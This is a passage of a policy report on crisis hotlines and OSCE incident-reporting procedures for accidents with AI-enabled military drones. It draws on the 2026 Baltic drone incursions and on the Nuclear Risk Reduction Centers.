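# Points of contact and crisis hotlines for accidents with AI weapons

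## How a weapon failure can be mistaken for an attack

A point of contact is an office or officer that a state designates in advance to send and receive messages about military incidents. A crisis hotline is a direct communication link between governments or militaries that both ends keep ready for emergencies. Some arms control researchers want states to use these tools for accidents with AI weapons. Here, AI weapons are weapons or military vehicles in which AI software performs tasks such as navigation or target recognition, whether or not a human approves each step.

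*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) describes a possible accident in which a drone's AI navigation fails, the drone flies into the airspace of a rival neighbour, and the neighbour takes the flight for a hostile act. Nobody ordered the drone to go there, but the neighbour cannot tell that by looking at it. Miotto, who works at the Conflict Prevention Centre of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), concludes that the drone's owner has to reassure the other side quickly and that crisis hotlines are a valuable way to do so.

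### From malfunction to response

Miotto's drone example is hypothetical and only a few lines long. Ukrainian drones repeatedly strayed over the Baltic states in 2026 during strikes on Russia, and these events show in more detail how a weapon failure can be mistaken for an attack.

The chain from weapon failure to suspected attack starts with a fault. By early December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen in Estonia, according to the defence minister's count in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One hit the chimney of a power plant. Possible causes include human or technical errors in setting the routes. When another drone crashed in Lithuania in October and damaged a moving car, Ukraine's foreign ministry suggested that Russian electronic warfare had diverted it, according to Daily Baltic's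 *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). Neither explanation depends on AI, and the later steps look much the same whatever caused the fault.

At this stage the owner may not know that anything is wrong, and may be unable to do much about it. Militaries give drones autonomy partly so that the drones can keep operating without a reliable radio link. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that operators without a link cannot call the system back.

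Next, the other side's sensors detect the drone or miss it. Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border at about 2 a.m. on 1 September (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). A week earlier, drone wreckage had turned up near the Estonian village of Aakre, and the authorities still do not know when that drone entered the country. A good radar track gives a drone's position and course but may not identify its owner. Latvia's armed forces described the drone that briefly crossed their border on 27 November as unidentified (Reuters, 2026, *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say*).

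Officers then have to decide why the drone is there, and they judge it in light of other recent events. *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, July 2026) covered a report that Russia had probably launched drones from ships to monitor military sites and test NATO's air defences. Anyone who takes that report seriously has grounds to suspect that the next stray drone was sent to probe defences. The assessment also takes time. In the Lithuanian case, the head of the country's crisis management centre said that public alerts went out late because the military was still working out whether the threat was real.

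On 1 September one of the drones headed for the Estonian city of Narva. Estonia activated ground-based air defences and warned the public, and Turkish fighters on NATO duty took off. The drone turned back towards Russia without crossing the border. About half an hour later another drone entered Estonia further south, but the jets did not fire. In May a Romanian aircraft had destroyed a drone over Estonia. NATO scrambled jets again in November after at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) described growing concern that the war was spilling over.

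All of this happened between friendly governments. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonian airspace, and Estonia found no evidence to the contrary in the surviving parts. In Miotto's case, the same drone flies over a rival country, whose government is already suspicious and may consider doing much more than shooting it down.

A message from the owner can give officers another explanation to weigh against attack while they are still interpreting what they see, before anyone has ordered a response. Ideally it arrives before the drone, if the owner has noticed the fault in time. Ukraine apologised for the Lithuanian crash on the same day and offered to share information, which may well have helped relations, but the military had already made its decisions about the alerts. Between rivals, even a message that late could matter, since a state that has shot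 down a drone may be considering what to do next.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph by the US research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A stray drone can therefore start an escalation if a neighbouring country sees it as a border violation, even if its owner sees only a lost aircraft.

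Accidental escalation is a rise in conflict set off by an event that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction. One of RAND's examples is a bombing raid that hits the wrong target because of a navigation error. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers attacked London by accident. The Royal Air Force launched its first raid on Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. RAND notes that real crises often mix accidental and deliberate escalation in this way. A hotline is useful because a call after the accident may change the decision to retaliate.

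Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately does something that intensifies a conflict, without foreseeing its effect on the other side. RAND's main example is Korea in 1950. United Nations forces drove north, and Washington dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to communicate its intention, but too subtly, and it then intervened. The same could happen with an AI weapon if a state deliberately sent a self-navigating reconnaissance drone along a border and its neighbour mistook the patrol for preparation for an attack. A call could help there too, but the caller could not truthfully claim that nobody had ordered the flight.

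Other writers define these terms differently. Barrett (2016), in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, also written for RAND, calls a nuclear conflict inadvertent when it begins with one nation mistaking an exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction for an attack or provocation. Egel (2021), in *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments*, likewise uses "inadvertent" for escalation that follows from a machine's uncorrected mistakes. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory, use "accidents" for malfunctions of AI systems and "inadvertent escalation" for what happens when leaders or operators use AI inappropriately. They add a separate category, unintentional conflict, for when uncertainty about an algorithm's behaviour keeps states from signalling clearly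 to each other. Miotto's drone would count as inadvertent escalation under Barrett's definition and accidental escalation under RAND's. From here on, this report uses the terms as RAND does, because RAND's distinction depends on whether anyone ordered the act, which is the first thing a worried neighbour will want to know.

How dangerous such accidents are is debatable. CNAS (2024) argued that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that history provides few examples of conflicts that policymakers did not authorise. That fits the chain above, in which somebody on the receiving side has to choose the response. A hotline is still useful if a government might authorise force because of a mistaken belief, though it would probably prevent few wars. The stray drones over Estonia led to alerts, wreckage and one drone destroyed in the air. But CNAS warned in 2021 that even a border crossing that doesn't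 lead to war can deepen suspicion and inflame public opinion.

### Why AI may add to the danger

Weapons went astray long before they had AI, but the new worry is partly that AI software fails in ways its owners do not expect. Its performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from the training data, even if a human would consider the difference irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness and gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. It also describes a weapon that was trained for many climates but tested only in temperate Europe, and that may do worse in the tropics. Testers can miss such weaknesses because the models are partly opaque, so nobody can be sure why a model made a given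 decision.

Armies already field weapons of this kind. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, and Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter among them. Their definition is narrower than the one above. It covers only systems in which AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, so it excludes a reconnaissance drone that just steers itself. That makes sense for regulating weapons, but a neighbouring country's radar operators cannot see which functions the software performs, and an unarmed drone in the wrong place can cause the same alarm as an armed one.

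Someone may also cause the failure on purpose. Miotto notes that malicious actors can manipulate training data so that a model fails or behaves in ways its users did not expect. The drone's owner could then honestly say that it ordered no attack, but be unable for some time to explain why the drone went where it did. Ukraine's suspicion of Russian electronic warfare shows a related difficulty, since someone other than the owner or the state the drone flies over may have sent it off course.

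People also make errors by trusting the machine too much. Shoker and colleagues discuss Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. The Vincennes carried Aegis, the most sophisticated anti-aircraft system of its day, and its crew took the airliner for a military aircraft. The commander of another American ship nearby had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian, but believed Aegis was better than human judgement and did not pass the assessment on. Aegis was not AI in the modern sense, so the case is an analogy, but the misplaced trust was on the side that fired. A state that uses AI to classify intruders could similarly trust a wrong classification and take someone else's malfunctioning drone for an attack.

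The faster a weapon reacts, the less chance its operators have to correct these errors, Egel argues. Errors are also harder to correct when nobody is on board. A pilot who strays over a border can notice, turn round and answer a radio call. Human troops can also work with a vague instruction, such as CNAS's example of "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming even where the rules no longer suit the situation. When an uncrewed drone crosses a border, the neighbouring country has to question the government that sent it, so it needs to know whom to call.

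Egel considers malfunctions a smaller problem than how other states interpret and react to what an autonomous weapon does. The Baltic incidents partly support this, since similar flights by a rival would have meant something quite different. If an autonomous system opens fire or crosses a line, the other side cannot easily tell whether its commanders intended it. CNAS concedes that this ambiguity is not new, because human soldiers also exceed their orders. Autonomy adds doubt about whether any human intended the act at all.

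### The OSCE and the recommendation

A hotline is one kind of confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM), an agreed step that shows other states what a military is doing so that they are less likely to misread it. Other examples are notifying neighbours of exercises, letting them send observers, and exchanging information about forces and budgets. The idea grew out of the Cold War. CNAS traces a series of such measures to June 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

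The OSCE has the longest experience with confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs). Its 57 participating States cover all of Europe, as well as Central Asia and North America, but do not include China. The OSCE's main agreement on CSBMs, the Vienna Document 2011, does not cover military uses of AI, but it contains a procedure for dangerous military incidents in which points of contact carry the messages. Miotto wants states to apply that procedure to AI weapons.

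According to this recommendation, points of contact can quickly give their counterparts technical and political information to warn them that a weapon may have failed and ease concern about what the military activity means. States outside the OSCE region should develop similar measures, such as crisis hotlines, to reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

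## The OSCE procedure for hazardous military incidents

Most of the Vienna Document 2011 covers routine measures such as data exchanges, notices of exercises and inspections. Chapter III, on risk reduction, applies when something has gone wrong or may be about to. Paragraph 17 of that chapter sets out the procedure for hazardous incidents, the document's term for dangerous military events that could harm another state or be misunderstood by it. Miotto wants states to use this procedure when an AI weapon fails.

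Paragraph 18 of the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) already contained the procedure in nearly the same words. The CSCE, or Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, became the OSCE in 1995. The commitments are political, so a state that ignores them breaks a promise to the other participating States but does not violate a treaty.

### Paragraph 17, step by step

Each state designates "a point to contact" for hazardous incidents in advance and tells all the other participating States who it is. The state can choose a ministry, a command centre or a single officer. The OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna keeps the list of contacts. An officer who needs to reach a neighbouring military at night can look up its contact, provided the list is up to date.

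When an incident happens, the state whose forces are involved should give the other states the information it has "in an expeditious manner". In Miotto's example, that duty falls on the drone's owner, not on the neighbour whose airspace the drone entered. The duty covers only "the information available", so the owner can report before its engineers know why the navigation failed. It could reasonably start with a short message that the drone is off course and that nobody sent it there. If the neighbour shoots the drone down, the neighbour's forces are involved too, and it should presumably report as well.

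Any state affected by the incident may also request clarification, and the state it asks must respond promptly. This could matter a lot for uncrewed weapons, because if the neighbour's radar operators see the drone first, the owner may learn of the incident from the neighbour's request. But the neighbour needs to know which state to ask. When an unidentified drone crosses the border, as one did in Latvia in November, the government has to guess who owns it or ask several states.

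Once the immediate danger has passed, states can discuss the incident in the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body in which all 57 states handle military matters. They can also raise it at the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting, where they review how they have carried out the Vienna Document. Miotto hopes that such discussions would clarify individual AI incidents and lead to broader talks about which kinds of malfunction endanger international security.

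Paragraph 17 preserves states' rights and duties under any other agreement on hazardous incidents and lets them report by additional means. Some of these other agreements regulate how forces behave. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) summarises the main ones, including the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents on and over the High Seas, whose parties promise to keep their ships well clear of each other to avoid collisions. Paragraph 17 has no such rules of conduct and covers only what states tell each other after an incident or, if possible, during it.

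The wording is weak in places. States "will" designate a contact and "will" respond promptly to requests for clarification, but the state whose forces are involved only "should" report the incident. The text sets no deadline in hours and does not define a hazardous incident, beyond stating the aim of preventing misunderstandings and limiting the effects on other states. In practice, the state that owns a stray drone decides whether it counts as a hazardous incident, and may decide that it doesn't to avoid embarrassment.

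The procedure is also limited to the document's zone of application, roughly Europe as far as the Urals plus Central Asia. The United States and Canada take part in the OSCE, but an incident over their own territory would fall outside the zone.

### How the Communications Network carries a message

The 1992 text already recommended sending these messages through a dedicated network, but it did not rule out telephone calls. The Netherlands set up the network that year. It now links around 150 stations in almost all participating States' capitals, according to the OSCE's overview page *Communications Network*. The Conflict Prevention Centre runs it around the clock.

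Each station consists of a computer and a device that encrypts everything passing to and from Vienna over the internet. To report a stray drone, an official would write the message at a station in the capital, and servers at a secure site in Vienna would pass it on to the stations in the other capitals. States use the network mainly for notifications under arms control agreements and for their yearly reports on military forces.

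The OSCE's *Decision No. 5/99* (1999), adopted by the Forum for Security Co-operation, sets the rules for the network. Participating States undertake to monitor the network so that they can send and receive notifications 24 hours a day. Each must designate a contact who can handle the traffic. States designate this contact separately from the hazardous-incident contact in paragraph 17, and they need not give both jobs to the same office. If the jobs go to different offices, those offices need a quick way to reach each other.

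Anything a state sends over the network counts as its official communication, so a message about a malfunction carries more weight than an informal call between officers who know each other. Official status may also slow the message down, since officials tend to want a superior's approval before committing their government to an account of what happened.

Language differences can also cause delays. For routine notifications, states fill in agreed formats that exist in all six OSCE working languages. They can write free text in any of the six. Under the 1999 rules, senders should consider how quickly the recipient will understand the message and add a translation where needed. Every state names at least two languages in which it would prefer to receive messages. A message about a lost drone will probably need some free text, so a prudent state would translate the likely sentences in advance.

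The location of the stations is a bigger weakness when a weapon is already in the air. The network connects foreign and defence ministries and the agencies that handle arms control inspections, but the officers deciding whether to fire on a drone work elsewhere. Someone in the ministry has to pass the message on to them while it is still useful.

However, the network is easy to adapt. The 1999 decision allows states to agree to use it for other purposes, and the OSCE's contacts for cyber incidents already use it under *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 5/17*. A group of states could therefore start exchanging reports on AI weapons without amending the Vienna Document. Miotto also suggests storing incident data on the network, such as the location, the type of weapon and whether the problem was an airspace violation or a misidentified target.

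### Paragraph 16 and Ukraine's request in 2021

Paragraph 16, in the same chapter, contains the better-known procedure. It covers unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activities of military forces outside their normal peacetime locations, if another state is worried about them. The typical case is a troop build-up near a border.

Under this mechanism, a worried state explains its concern and requests an explanation from the other state, which must reply within 48 hours. All participating States receive copies of the request and the reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can ask for a meeting with the other state or with all participating States, to be held within 48 hours. Paragraph 17 is simpler. It relies on the owner of the failed weapon to report the incident, and sets no timetable.

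For an accident with an AI weapon, 48 hours is far too long. The drones that approached Estonia in September came and went within a night. Paragraph 16 would be more useful if a state kept sending self-navigating drones along a border and its neighbour wanted to know why, although a few drones might not count as "militarily significant".

In the spring of 2021, Russia was massing forces near Ukraine's border and in Crimea. According to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*, Ukraine invoked paragraph 16 on 9 April, after Russia had left earlier questions unanswered, and asked the next day for a meeting at the OSCE. (The article dates the meeting request to 2022, apparently by mistake.) Russia did not attend, and the American, German, French and Polish missions to the OSCE called its absence "unhelpful".

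Since the 1992 version of the Vienna Document, states involved in such a matter have undertaken to be represented when all participating States meet to discuss it, but no one can force them to attend.

This is a poor record for Chapter III, but it is weaker evidence against paragraph 17, because Russia was moving its forces deliberately and had little reason to explain itself. A government whose drone has strayed usually wants its neighbour to know it was a mistake. Convincing the neighbour is harder, particularly if that government stayed away from the last meeting.

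### Miotto's case for using paragraph 17

Researchers and companies have proposed many confidence-building measures for military AI, some of which concern the software itself. For example, developers could publish system cards, which describe what a model can do and where it falls short. Miotto doubts that rival states would ever agree to this, because a state with advanced military AI does not want to tell its adversaries about biases and weaknesses they could exploit. Research on cyber security similarly suggests that states which distrust each other are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises.

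Even if a state willingly gave inspectors full access to its software, they could still be unable to vouch for it, because nobody is sure how to test military AI well enough to show that it will behave as its designers intended.

Miotto proposes concentrating on the hardware. If a state uses a self-navigating drone to gather intelligence along its border, its neighbour may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether it signals a change in military posture. The state can answer those questions without revealing any code. The Vienna Document already provides for demonstrations of new types of major weapons, so a state could demonstrate a self-steering armoured vehicle while keeping the algorithm and training data secret. Between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE adopted sixteen comparable voluntary measures for cyber security, including exchanges of information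 on doctrine and strategy.

A software failure matters to the neighbour because the drone then does something that doesn't fit its owner's stated intentions. The neighbour needs a message about the drone but doesn't need to inspect its code. States have already designated contacts under paragraph 17 who can send such a message, and the network for sending it is already operating.

This argument is sensible and its modesty is a strength, but Miotto's reason for expecting states to keep quiet about their software also applies to malfunctions. A government that reports a navigation failure tells a rival that its drones can get lost, and perhaps under what conditions. It can reveal less by reporting where the drone is and that nobody ordered the flight, without giving the cause. The failure is hardly a secret by then, since the drone is already over the rival's territory. Governments will be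 more tempted to stay silent when the other side may not have noticed the stray drone.

Paragraph 17 also may not apply to AI at all. The Vienna Document doesn't cover military AI, and Miotto thinks it could apply only if it were updated, which is unlikely now that Russia's war against Ukraine has destroyed so much trust. Miotto therefore recommends voluntary measures that draw on the document.

Paragraph 17 seems to cover AI weapons without an update, because it refers to hazardous incidents of a military nature and does not mention any technology. If a drone crosses a border because its AI misread the terrain, the incident is as hazardous as if a gyroscope had broken, and the drone's owner should report it. An update would matter more for the yearly data exchange, which uses fixed categories of equipment. For accidents, states lack a shared understanding that the paragraph covers failures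 of AI weapons and that they will report such failures quickly.

The study's scope is a more serious limit. Miotto considers only AI in the kinds of weapons that the Vienna Document covers, such as battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles and combat aircraft. This excludes warships and the systems for commanding and communicating with nuclear forces. A misread failure in a nuclear command system could be far more dangerous than a stray reconnaissance drone, and Miotto does not show that a list of contacts in Vienna would be enough to handle it.

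Miotto's employer, the Conflict Prevention Centre, keeps that list and runs the network, so the study draws on close knowledge of how the procedure works. Working there may also make it easier for Miotto to see the value of the existing tools than the reasons states have neglected them.

### Earlier proposals from Vestner and Nadibaidze

Between 2019 and 2021, before Miotto wrote, the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly and its Forum for Security Co-operation both held formal debates on military AI. The debates touched on whether to update the Vienna Document.

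Tobias Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, spoke at one of these debates in May 2021. The outline of the talk, *The OSCE's Potential to Reduce Uncertainty regarding the Military Use of AI* (Vestner, 2021), described the main problem as uncertainty about how states would use AI and how it would affect regional security. Vestner argued that confidence-building measures are hard to design without a better idea of those effects, and that states should begin by telling each other which tasks they give to AI and under what conditions, how they fit it into their command structures, and what they do to keep humans in control and to use proper data.

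Miotto favours moving sooner. A state can tell a neighbour that a drone is lost without understanding the strategic effects of AI. But the kind of exchange Vestner proposed would make such a message more useful, because a neighbour that already knows how the drone is supposed to operate can compare the explanation with that knowledge.

In *Commitment to Control over Weaponised Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Nadibaidze, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern Denmark, called on the OSCE's participating States to agree on guiding principles for the use of AI weapons and issue a political declaration committing them to human control over the use of force. A realistic starting point would be to exchange information on AI weapons through the OSCE's existing confidence-building measures.

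France, Russia and the United Kingdom all said that humans must stay in control of weapons, but they meant different things by it. France wanted to prohibit only "fully" autonomous weapons. Russia opposed a binding ban and wanted a definition that allowed for legitimate defence interests. The United Kingdom defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which excluded much of what other governments would call autonomous. One state could therefore develop a weapon that it considered ordinary but another considered a lethal autonomous weapon. An incident report could cause the same confusion if a drone's owner describes it as under human control and the recipient takes this to mean that someone was steering it.

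Nadibaidze thought the OSCE was a promising place to settle this because both Russia and the United States belong to it and rivals had reached agreements there during the Cold War. Nadibaidze acknowledged in the essay that the need for consensus can hold up decisions, as it has a good deal since then.

### Who still applies the Vienna Document

*Improving communication to prevent accidental war* (Liechtenstein, 2019) reported that, even before the invasion, states had been unable to agree on modernising the agreement, although Russian and NATO aircraft were flying dangerously close to each other over the Baltic. The Dutch ambassador who chaired the OSCE's informal talks on military security hoped at the time to collect good practice on preventing incidents, and perhaps to turn it into a code of conduct.

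Alexander Graef, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, gives the fullest recent account in *From crisis to strategy* (2025). He counted more than 100 amendments that delegations had proposed since 2011, of which states had adopted four minor ones, so Miotto's pessimism about an update to cover AI looks well founded.

Russia stopped applying the inspection rules in January 2022, citing COVID-19. Weeks earlier, its officers had inspected Latvian forces under the same document. Russia and Ukraine have since dropped out of the annual exchange of military information. EU and NATO members and their partners have ruled out inspections in Russia and Belarus under their "no business as usual" policy. The meetings of the heads of national verification centres, which run the inspections, also stopped. Informal meetings took their place in 2024 and 2025, without Russia or Belarus.

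Graef names no other states that have left the annual exchange, which suggests that the rest were still taking part in March 2025. Participation in 2026 is less clear. In June the OSCE's *Counting weapons, building peace* (2026) described the document as binding on all 57 participating States and acknowledged that the wider arms control system was under pressure, but did not list which states were complying. The 57 states did still agree by consensus to hold that month's Annual Security Review Conference in Vienna.

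The breakdown affects the last step of paragraph 17 most directly. Several planned meetings of the Forum for Security Co-operation did not take place in 2023 and 2024 because Russia blocked the agenda. Most NATO and EU members have declined to discuss confidence-building measures with Russia and Belarus while the fighting continues, because they think such talks would make Russia's violations look normal. When Spain announced in January 2025 that it would host a debate in the Forum on the responsible military use of emerging technologies, Russia objected that the Forum was the wrong place. It pointed to the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which Nadibaidze had described four years earlier as stalling.

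The earlier steps need less agreement. A state can send a report through the network without anyone adopting an agenda, and its neighbour can reply the same way. It is hard to tell whether states do this. Miotto cites no case in which a state used paragraph 17. Graef gives no count either, and wrote that states had not applied Chapter III at all during the war and that nobody had invoked its procedure for unusual military activities since March 2022.

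States may still have used the procedure without publicity, since the messages between governments are encrypted. One of the network's applications can be used to analyse everything states have sent since the network began, so the participating States could presumably count the reports. A published count would help anyone deciding whether to copy the procedure.

In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone near Crimea, and the US Air Force had to crash the drone into the Black Sea. Graef writes that states handle incidents like this mainly through bilateral channels, if they handle them at all. The OSCE's role would be to support contacts between militaries and help them review incidents afterwards. This is a smaller role than Miotto has in mind, and the urgent first message would go over a direct line between the two governments.

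The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025) lists dependence on political will among the problems that weaken the OSCE's instruments. Paragraph 17 requires fairly little political will, because a state can report its own accident without waiting for the other 56. But its government must have kept its contact point staffed and be willing to admit a failure to a rival, possibly within minutes.

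## Setting up a line: who answers, which incidents count and how it is tested

Paragraph 17 of the Vienna Document gives a state's neighbours the name of a contact, but it does not ensure that anyone there will answer at night or know what to do. Governments that want a dependable line for accidents with AI weapons need to agree beforehand on who answers it, which incidents it covers and how it is tested.

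### Which level should answer

The great advantage of a hotline between leaders, like the one from 1963, is that leaders can commit the state. If a president says that nobody ordered the drone across the border and that the air force has grounded the rest of the fleet, other officials are unlikely to overrule that. But a president knows far less about the drone than its operators do, and will want a briefing before calling. Aides may also hesitate to wake a president over one lost aircraft.

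Defence ministries command both the weapons that go astray and the forces that might shoot at them, so a minister can explain an accident and also order a unit to hold its fire. But senior officials may be reluctant to take such calls. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in February 2023, the People's Liberation Army refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report one researcher's explanation that people in the Chinese system mainly want to avoid being blamed for a mistake or having to take the message to their superiors. That incentive is not unique to China, since answering a line that is used only in a crisis is risky for any official.

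Regional commanders have the radar picture and can act on a message within minutes. American and Russian forces in Syria had a line between commanders. According to *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), it worked as intended at first and let the two sides coordinate in real time, though Russia later used it for threats. A commander can say where a drone is and that their unit did not send it there, but may not know what else the government is planning, and a suspicious neighbour will be aware of that.

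A permanently staffed centre always has trained duty officers awake to answer messages. They cannot settle anything themselves, but answering is routine for them, and they can pass a message to a minister or a commander. This seems the best option for the first message about a failed weapon. Leaders and ministers can still use their own lines if the incident grows.

### How the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers work

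The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow are the standard example of a staffed centre. U.S. senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centers" in 1982, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). They wanted the centres to exchange information on missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea. The two governments signed an agreement in September 1987, and the centres began formal operations on 1 April 1988.

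Most of the centres' work since then has been routine. The United States and the Soviet Union had just signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, which required many notifications. By the end of 1988 the centres had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, almost all of them under that treaty. These messages are easy to handle because the two sides have agreed in advance which events to report, so nobody has to debate whether to mention one. The officer on watch translates the message and sends it to the agencies that need it.

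Such a notice may need only a few details. In August 2026, the United States and 40 other states called for at least a day's warning of ballistic missile and space launches, including the launch site, the class of missile and the direction of flight, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *США совместно с 40 странами призвали заранее информировать о запусках ракет* (2026). If every notice has the same few fields, an officer can quickly read one in a foreign language.

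A stray drone would not fit any of these formats. The nearest precedent is a message that no treaty required. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces, and officials worried that Russia would misunderstand. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) recounts that normal military communications with Russia were down because a hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon. The centre's line still worked, and it carried a short message to the Russian Defence Ministry explaining that the alert was due to the emergency and was "not directed at Russia".

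The State Department calls messages like this goodwill messages and considers them one of the centre's main successes. However, Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, gave the order to send this one. Such senior approval is reasonable for a change in the alert level of the whole armed forces, but a drone may cross a border ten minutes after its operators lose control of it. Duty officers would need a text that their superiors had approved months earlier.

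The Russian centre is in the Defence Ministry and the American one is in the State Department, so American duty officers have to get information about a weapon from another department. A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026), would give the American centre a legal basis and require a protocol for working with other agencies, including liaison roles. That protocol could matter more for AI weapons than anything on the international side of the line.

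The centres carry much less traffic than they used to. Until March 2023 the American centre received more than 1,000 messages a year from Russia, overwhelmingly under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces. Russia then suspended the treaty, and American officials told Hammer that they expected notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. New START expired in February 2026.

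Russia still notifies the United States of missile launches on a reciprocal basis, its Foreign Ministry said in August 2026, according to the state-owned outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The ministry dismissed the appeal by the 41 states as legally unsound and said the appeal was aimed at countries without such an arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) adds that Russian officials have reiterated their commitment to nuclear crisis communication. These policy statements do not show how many messages still pass, but neither government seems to want to close the line.

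The line outlived New START partly because it did not depend on the treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that neither the centres nor the leaders' hotline arose as part of a formal treaty. States that want a line for AI weapons would therefore do well to set it up separately from any agreement limiting those weapons, since such an agreement may take years to negotiate and may then collapse.

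Extending the model has been difficult. The United States has proposed launch notices and crisis communication among all five recognised nuclear powers, but the five had not agreed by May 2026. China reportedly gave Washington little warning before testing a submarine-launched missile in July. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could revive the proposal.

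### Diplomats, technical staff or both

A duty officer can pass on a message but often cannot answer questions about it. The neighbour will want to know where the drone is heading and whether anyone can still control it, which only its operators can say. The neighbour will also want to know what the government intends, which requires someone with the authority to speak for it.

States have built contact networks with both kinds of people for cyber incidents. Conciliation Resources' *Confidence building measures* describes how one might work. If hackers attack a country's power grid or hospitals and the attack seems to come from another country, the victim's contact notifies the contact there and asks for steps to stop it. That country may have had nothing to do with the attack, just as a state may get a call about a drone that turns out to belong to someone else.

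The OSCE's network is based on the eighth of its cyber measures. Szilvia Tóth, a cyber security officer at the OSCE, told the network's fourth annual meeting that 98% of participating States had nominated at least one policy or technical contact. That is all but one of the 57, including states that have very poor relations with each other. The figure includes states that nominated only one kind of contact, so it does not show how many have both. The OSCE also held a meeting on bridging the gap between policy and technical staff, which suggests that listing both does not ensure they work together.

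The United Nations has a newer and larger directory. It opened in May 2024, when 92 states had named contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The number reached 116 by February 2025. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) covers the session where delegates discussed it. Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) reports that the number had passed 120 by that October. Roughly a third of UN members had still not joined. In 2026 the directory came under a permanent UN body on cyber security, the Global Mechanism. At the body's first substantive session in July, Russia's delegation stressed the need to improve the directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

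Rivals will exchange names and telephone numbers even now, but it is much less clear what happens when somebody uses them. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study for the think tank interface, found that there is still little research on how states put such commitments into practice. Cyber contacts also tend to have more time to act. A call an hour after an attack on a power grid is still useful because the grid may take days to restore, whereas an hour after a drone has crossed a border, the neighbour has usually decided how to respond.

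The best arrangement for AI weapons is probably a single phone number staffed by a diplomat and a technical officer. The officer should come from the command that operates the weapon, because a software engineer at the manufacturer may understand the AI better but won't know where the weapon is. If a state can staff only one post overnight, it should choose the officer. A diplomat wouldn't know the weapon's position either, while the officer can read out a statement of intent that the foreign ministry approved in advance.

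Small states may struggle to staff a separate line. Vanuatu's delegate told a UN session in 2026 that administrations like Vanuatu's run all their channels at once, often through the same few officials, according to the UN transcript. The delegate said confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", not from the number of channels. Such a state would do better to have an existing duty desk handle AI weapons incidents than to open another line that nobody watches.

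### Which incidents count

Governments can base the reporting threshold, the rule for which incidents they must report, on effects or on cause. A rule based on effects covers events such as a weapon crossing a border or opening fire, whatever the reason, while one based on cause covers events in which the AI was at fault. The choice greatly affects which calls governments make and when.

| Event | Rule based on effects | Rule based on an AI fault |
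|---|---|---|
| Navigation software misreads the terrain and a drone crosses the border | Report at once | Report once engineers find the fault |
| Jamming drives a drone across the border | Report at once | No report, or an argument about whether the AI should have coped |
| An operator enters the wrong route and the drone crosses the border | Report at once | No report |
| Targeting software selects a neighbour's patrol boat and the operator stops it | No report | Report |

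A rule based on cause is hard to apply because the owner often doesn't know the cause when it needs to call. The operators may see only that a drone has left its route or stopped transmitting. A misreading by the navigation software, jamming, a broken sensor or a typing error in the flight plan would all look like this. The best evidence is in the drone's memory, and the drone may be across the border.

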